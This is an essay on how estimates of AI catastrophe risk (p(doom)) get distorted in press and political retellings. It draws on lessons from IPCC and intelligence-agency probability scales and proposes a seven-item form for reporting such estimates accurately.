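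The phrase "without regulation" could become as ambiguous in AI risk estimates as "business as usual" is in climate projections. Some listeners may think Max Tegmark's phrase "completely unregulated AI" refers to a worst case, while others may think it describes current policy.

### Fixed meanings for "likely"

The US intelligence agencies became interested in standard wording after a misunderstanding in 1951. Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, had helped to write that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed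 on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent proposed giving each phrase a numerical range, so that "probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12 points. The agencies eventually adopted the same idea in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually known as ICD 203. The IPCC has its own scale.

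| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

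An event with a 60 percent chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" may wrongly assume the chance is below 90 percent, since the authors could otherwise have written "very likely".

#### Likelihood and confidence

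Both organisations separate the likelihood of an event from the writer's confidence in that judgment. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. They might also give a football team they have never heard of a 50 percent chance of winning, but with very low confidence, and would change the number after learning almost anything about the two teams. The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

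ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" contains both "high" and "unlikely", and a hurried reader may remember the wrong one. The National Intelligence University found that such sentences confused senior officials, and that definitions of the confidence levels varied. All the definitions were based mainly on the quality of the sources, but some also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving the analysts.

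#### Do readers use the official meanings?

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the IPCC's scale by showing people sentences from its reports and asking what probabilities the authors had in mind. The largest study, which Budescu (2016) summarised for the IPCC, collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One sentence stated that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, which on the IPCC's scale means a chance of at least 90 percent. According to Budescu's university, Fordham, only a small minority answered in that range, and most put the chance at around 70 percent.

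People generally interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than it intended, and the error was larger for "very unlikely" than for "very likely". Their answers also varied with their politics and views on climate change.

Printing the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (90 percent chance or greater)", helped people more than giving them the table of official meanings. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of people who answered within the IPCC's range, though that share may still have been a minority.

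A test of ICD 203 with 924 people had a similar result. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, people's interpretations matched the standard 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent without guidance. Putting the range in a separate table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer did not help much. Researchers have also adjusted the official ranges to fit what people already take the words to mean, which improved understanding among both the public and intelligence analysts.

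#### AI estimates in official language

Neither scale works well for AI catastrophe estimates, because most of the disagreement is among small probabilities. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3 percent chance of extinction, which would be "almost no chance" under ICD 203, although it means 240 million expected deaths. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would be "very unlikely", a weaker warning than he intends.

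On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" would cover both the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the public's 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A new scale could add terms for tiny probabilities, but Budescu's results suggest that few readers would learn them. The lesson from his experiments that does apply to AI is to print the number in the sentence.

Stating confidence separately also suits AI estimates. When Hinton calls his figure a "wild guess", he is expressing low confidence, and newspapers that print the 10 to 20 percent without that remark omit how unsure he is. By the IPCC's criteria, nearly every estimate of AI catastrophe would deserve low confidence, since the evidence is thin and experts disagree widely. The label would therefore not help a reader choose between Hinton's estimate and Carlsmith's, but it would distinguish both from an engineer's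 estimate of the chance of a plane crash.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An expert might leave out a range or a confidence level for fear of losing the public's trust. In 2020 the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. People read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw no statement of uncertainty, some saw a numerical range, and others saw a verbal warning, for instance that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, with the site's own readers.

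People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a range or in words, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when words were used. A range shows how wrong the figure might be, while a phrase like "somewhat higher or lower" leaves people to imagine it. This is a good reason to write "between 1 and 10 percent" rather than "about 5 percent, though this is very uncertain".

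The experiments concerned facts that are measurable in principle, such as how many people moved to a country. Statisticians can calculate a range for such a figure from the size of their sample, but a range around an AI estimate has no standard meaning. Carlsmith's 1 to 10 percent describes how far his opinion moved from day to day, while Karnofsky's "10-90%" describes which opinions he considered reasonable in one scenario. An expert who gives a range therefore has to explain what it covers, and even then people may trust the range less than an official statistic with a margin of error.

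Saying that the evidence is weak seems to reduce trust more than giving a range does. In 2022 Claudia Schneider and colleagues reported three experiments in which 6,489 people read public health information with or without a label describing the quality of the evidence. People who saw a "low quality" label trusted the information less and relied on it less in their decisions than people who saw no label. Labelling the quality as uncertain had a similar effect. A "high quality" label made no significant difference, apparently because people assume that evidence is good unless someone warns them.

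If readers make the same assumption about AI estimates, they will give an unlabelled "10 percent" more weight than the person who gave it would want. An expert who says the figure is a guess may lose some of the readers' trust, but only the trust that came from mistaking the guess for a measurement.

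## What the cases share, and a form for reporting AI estimates

Journalists and politicians usually copy the percentage in an AI estimate correctly but change other details, such as the event, the date, the condition or the speaker's name. An editor who checks only the number against the source will therefore miss most of the errors.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron made such a change in a House of Lords debate in January 2026. According to the official record on Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of "AI destroying humanity" at between 10 and 25 percent. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave those numbers for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which people could survive. Fairfax then asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, a request that his version of the estimate supports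 more directly than Amodei's does.

An accurate quotation can also leave out a condition. At Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, Max Tegmark put the risk of ending civilization well above 20 percent if AI development continued without any regulation. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* ended the quotation just before the "if", though its title kept "unregulated". The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), so many people probably know Tegmark's remark only from a summary.

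The table sets these two cases beside others, including one from climate research.

| Original estimate | Retelling | Who made the change | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024: more than 50% on his own reasoning, 10–20% after allowing for other people's | Only the 10–20% | Hinton himself, then the press | Lowered |
| Hinton, 2024: 10–20%, with no date | 10–20% within thirty years | *The Guardian* | Raised |
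| Hinton, 2025: 10–20% that AI takes control | 10–20% that AI wipes out humanity | The press, then Sanders | Raised |
| Amodei: 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | 10–25% that AI destroys humanity | Lord Fairfax | Raised |
| AI Impacts, 2023: half of respondents gave at least 5% to extinction or severe disempowerment | A 5% chance of extinction | The researchers' own headings, then the press | Raised by the new event, lowered by the loss of "at least" |
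| Christiano, 2023: 50% once AI reaches human level | 50% chance of doom | Headline writers | Raised |
| Hubinger, 2026: more than 10% within ten years | 10% by 2030 | Chen's headline | Raised by the new date, lowered by the loss of "more than" |
| The same estimate | 10% "without proper safeguards" | Maxwell | Lowered |
| Tegmark, 2026: well over 20%, if AI is completely unregulated | Well over 20% | Citizen Portal | Raised |
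| Karnofsky: in one scenario, estimates below 10% or above 90% are unreasonable | His own p(doom) is 10–90% | Wikipedia | Unclear |
| Climate researchers: about 4.3°C of warming under the assumptions of RCP8.5 | "Business as usual" | Other researchers | Raised |

Several of these changes happened before a journalist was involved. Others accumulated as the estimates were repeated. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* told readers that Hinton had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, which both changes the event and adds a deadline. It then put the title's question to five experts, and three said no. Those three may disagree with Hinton less than the introduction suggests.

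### Errors that make the risk look smaller

The table has more increases than decreases, but that doesn't show that exaggeration is more common. People are more likely to notice an alarming mistake than a reassuring one, and nobody has counted either kind in a random sample of articles.

Several mistakes in coverage of AI Impacts' 2023 survey made the risk look smaller. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5 percent. Business Insider's *There's only a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct* (2024) reported that almost 58 percent thought the threat was "about 5%". FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) kept "at least" in the headline but dropped it in the article. In fact, 38 percent of respondents, or about two thirds of the 58 percent, gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

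The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* also changed the group a figure described. It reported that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes, but that share applied only to the optimists, the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

A report can be alarming in tone and still understate what its source found. All three articles probably frightened some readers, so nobody would think they played down the risk.

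### Seven things to report

A reader can interpret an AI estimate, and compare it with others, if the report gives seven pieces of information.

| Item | A case that shows the need | What supports including it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Amodei's catastrophe for civilization became the end of humanity | Good sense |
| Time window | Hubinger's ten years became 2030 | Good sense and arithmetic |
| Condition | Tegmark's "if" disappeared | Good sense, with some experimental evidence on where to put it |
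| Source, and whose view it is | Coxon got the credit for Hubinger's number, and Hinton has two estimates | Good sense |
| Question asked | The public's 2% became 1 in 30 million when researchers asked differently | Experiments showing that the question changes the answer |
| Spread of opinion | IFLScience mistook a median for a mean | Experiments showing that a range costs little trust |
| Date | Wikipedia dated Shane Legg's 2011 estimate to 2025 | Good sense |

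The strongest experimental evidence supports reporting how the question was asked. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two formats when it asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the year by which they thought this would be 50 percent likely, and others gave its probability by a fixed year. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 50 percent date was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. If a journalist reports either date without the format, readers can't tell that it depends partly on how the question was asked.

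These experiments show that wording affects respondents' answers, but not that readers understand an estimate better when they know the wording. Nobody seems to have tested the seven items together. The argument for most of the items is that a percentage has no definite meaning without them.

A writer can show the spread of a group's estimates without statistical terms. For example, on the question about extremely bad outcomes, half of AI Impacts' respondents gave a probability of at least 5 percent, and one in ten gave at least 25 percent. Readers can then see that the respondents didn't all agree on 5 percent, and that the figure is a probability rather than the share of respondents who expect such an outcome.

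When the speaker hasn't supplied an item, the report should leave it open. *The Guardian* gave Hinton's estimate a deadline, and Maxwell gave Hubinger's a condition, where the honest entry would have been "not stated". A complete report of Hubinger's estimate could read:

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He was replying to a colleague's resignation, and he neither made the estimate conditional on anything nor explained it. He considers the risk from present models low but is worried about superintelligence.

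This takes about 60 words. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* gives the speaker, the event, the time window and the qualifier "more than" in one sentence.

### A version for headlines

A headline has room for perhaps five of these details, in a sentence like this:

*If [condition], [speaker] sees [number] chance of [event] by [date].*

If the speaker gave no condition or date, the sentence reporting the estimate leaves them out. It should keep any "more than" or "at least" with the number, so that readers don't mistake a lower limit for a best guess.

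The condition comes first because editors tend to cut from the end. Tegmark put his after the number, and Citizen Portal cut it. In the transcript *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, David Krueger says that the risk is above 50 percent, then adds in a separate sentence that this is "if we don't do anything". Paul Christiano's September 2026 warning began with "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and Axios printed it whole. Three examples prove little, but they are consistent with Adams and colleagues' trial of health press releases, in which reporters kept caution more often when it was part of the main claim than when it was in a separate sentence.

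| Published headline | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon" | Anthropic researcher sees over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036 |
| "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists" | Half of surveyed AI researchers see 5% or higher risk AI ends or disempowers humanity |
| "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'" | If AI matches people, 50% chance humanity ruins its future, ex-OpenAI researcher says |

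The new headlines are one to three words longer than the old ones, and they aren't perfect. The second leaves out that the disempowerment in the survey question was permanent and severe, so a reader might imagine something milder. The third replaces "doom" with an event from Christiano's own list.

Some published headlines need no rewriting. Fox Business's headline about Hubinger included the speaker, the word "over", the event and the time window. CBS News left out the time window in its headline. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) had "within the next decade" in the article but "within the decade" in the subheading. Without "next", a reader could take the phrase to mean by 2030.

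### Proposals to replace p(doom)

The form keeps the percentage and adds to it. Other people would replace the question.

#### Dropping the term

Isaac King wants people to stop using the term p(doom). He would name the exact events under discussion when talking to people who understand probability, and use ordinary language with everyone else, such as saying that AI companies are gambling on an unproven technology. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities odd, and that attaching one to an already strange claim makes the claim easier to dismiss. He also thinks the term has become a sign of group membership among people worried about AI.

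His advice to name the event is the first item on the form. His advice to avoid numbers in public is harder to accept because, like Gold's, it hides how large a risk the speaker has in mind.

The events of September 2026 are also some evidence against his view that numbers put the public off. Coxon's post gave no probability and reached an enormous audience. But Axios reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it in a post that included a number. How much the number contributed is unclear, since Hubinger was also a senior employee confirming the story from inside the company.

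Asking people for their p(doom) is useful as a quick way to find out whether their views are far apart. Someone who answers 0.1 percent and someone who answers 50 percent probably do disagree about AI. But a person who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully answer "almost zero" if they take doom to mean that nobody survives.

#### Splitting it in two

Another proposal is to report the chance that someone builds AGI separately from the chance of catastrophe if they do. This distinguishes disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it is.

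Splitting the estimate also lets a headline writer print the conditional figure alone, which makes a better story because it is usually higher than the overall risk. Anyone who publishes the two parts should therefore publish the overall figure beside them, along with any risk from AI short of AGI. The conditional figure still combines futures in which governments and companies are careful with futures in which they are not.

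#### Asking about action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI are among the most pessimistic, dislikes the question too. He would rather ask people to name the smallest policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show what they think causes the danger and give legislators a policy to act on.

The question is hard to answer, partly because such a policy may not exist. For example, either of two treaties might work, in which case neither is necessary, or five modest measures might work only together, in which case none is sufficient. The question also doesn't specify who would adopt the policy or whether anyone could enforce it.

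Yudkowsky's question also depends on probability. No policy can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so each person has to decide how much remaining risk counts as prevention. One expert might call a treaty sufficient if it left a 1 percent risk, and another if it left 20 percent. They could name the same treaty even though their estimates of the remaining risk differ by a factor of twenty. Asking for the risk with and without the treaty would reveal this difference.

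A related suggestion is to ask how likely catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence soon, with today's methods and under today's conditions, and to ask separately for the overall risk. The first answer shows how hard the speaker thinks the problem is. The difference between the two answers shows how much the speaker expects people to delay, improve their methods or take more care.

However, developers will probably use different methods by the time they can build superintelligence. The first answer could then be far higher than the risk the speaker expects, and a headline that omitted its condition could greatly exaggerate the speaker's view.

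The form can record answers to most of these questions, because each is about an event under a different condition. A reporter covering a bill should ask for the risk with and without the law. In an interview about one person's general outlook, the overall risk is usually enough.

### Objections to the form

#### Headlines have no room

Seven items won't fit in a headline, but the most important ones often will. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, included a condition and the words "or greater" in 12 words. The Independent's headline on the same survey left out both and was 13 words long. Business Insider's was 18 words long and included the word "only".

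Space is therefore not the main obstacle. An editor may expect fewer people to click on a headline that begins with "if". The trial by Adams and colleagues found that softer claims in press releases didn't reduce news coverage, but it measured what journalists covered, not what readers opened. This part of the objection is therefore untested and still unanswered.

An editor who has to cut something should cut the detail that changes the claim least, such as a condition the speaker is almost sure will be met.

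#### Precise conditions make a guess look scientific

The Cosmos Institute argues that a p(doom) has "the form of risk" but none of the mechanisms that make risk estimates trustworthy. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, and bettors can exploit a bookmaker's bad odds, but forecasters face no similar penalty for a bad estimate of extinction. By this argument, a carefully worded "20 percent by 2050, if companies build superintelligence" is worse than a bare "20 percent", because it looks even more like the result of a calculation.

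The form doesn't make an estimate better founded, and some readers may well mistake its clear wording for good evidence. But readers can make the same mistake with a bare number. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, and it thinks the average viewer would take this for a measurement of the danger. In the same essay, the institute reports that surveyed AI researchers give a mean of about 14 percent, without mentioning that the survey question included disempowerment and covered only the next hundred years.

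A writer can describe the event exactly while making clear that the number is uncertain, as in "Hinton calls it a wild guess, but puts the chance that AI takes control at 10 to 20 percent." The entry for the source should therefore include how the speaker arrived at the figure, even if it only says "He did not explain it."

The Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute, such as a prediction that AI systems above some level of ability will resist correction. Where such claims exist, they are more informative than a p(doom), but they don't help a reporter whose interviewee has just said "20 percent" on television.

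#### Speakers often do not know their own conditions

This is largely true. Hinton has used the same range for an apocalypse and for a takeover, and it is unclear whether Bengio assumed that governments would do nothing when he gave his estimate of 20 percent. A form will have gaps where the speaker never considered the details it requires.

A reporter can fill some of them by asking "Could people survive what you're describing?" and "Are you assuming that governments don't act?" Either question might have prevented years of confusion about Hinton's number. Krueger answered the second question without being asked.

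Someone who has never separated extinction from disempowerment may pick one on the spot because the question seems to require a choice, and the reporter will then print a distinction that played no part in the original estimate. To limit this risk, the reporter can ask whether the number changes once the speaker has chosen an event. If the speaker gives the same number for two very different events, the reporter should tell readers.

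#### Qualifications can bury a warning

Coxon complained in his resignation post that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to PBS News Hour. A company could use a form like this one for the same purpose, by surrounding an alarming estimate with so many conditions and reminders of uncertainty that readers would stop reading.

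The form gives some protection because it applies equally to details that make an estimate more alarming. It would restore Hubinger's "more than", Hinton's higher private estimate and the "at least" in AI Impacts' results. It would also exclude Maxwell's "without proper safeguards".

A qualification belongs beside the number only if removing it would change what the number means, as with "if companies build superintelligence." A general caution such as "experts disagree and the future is hard to predict" can go further down the article.

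Even a necessary condition can make a warning sound remote. Readers who see "if companies build superintelligence" may assume this is unlikely, even if the speaker thinks it will probably happen within five years. A reporter who includes the condition should ask the speaker how likely it is and print the answer next to the estimate.
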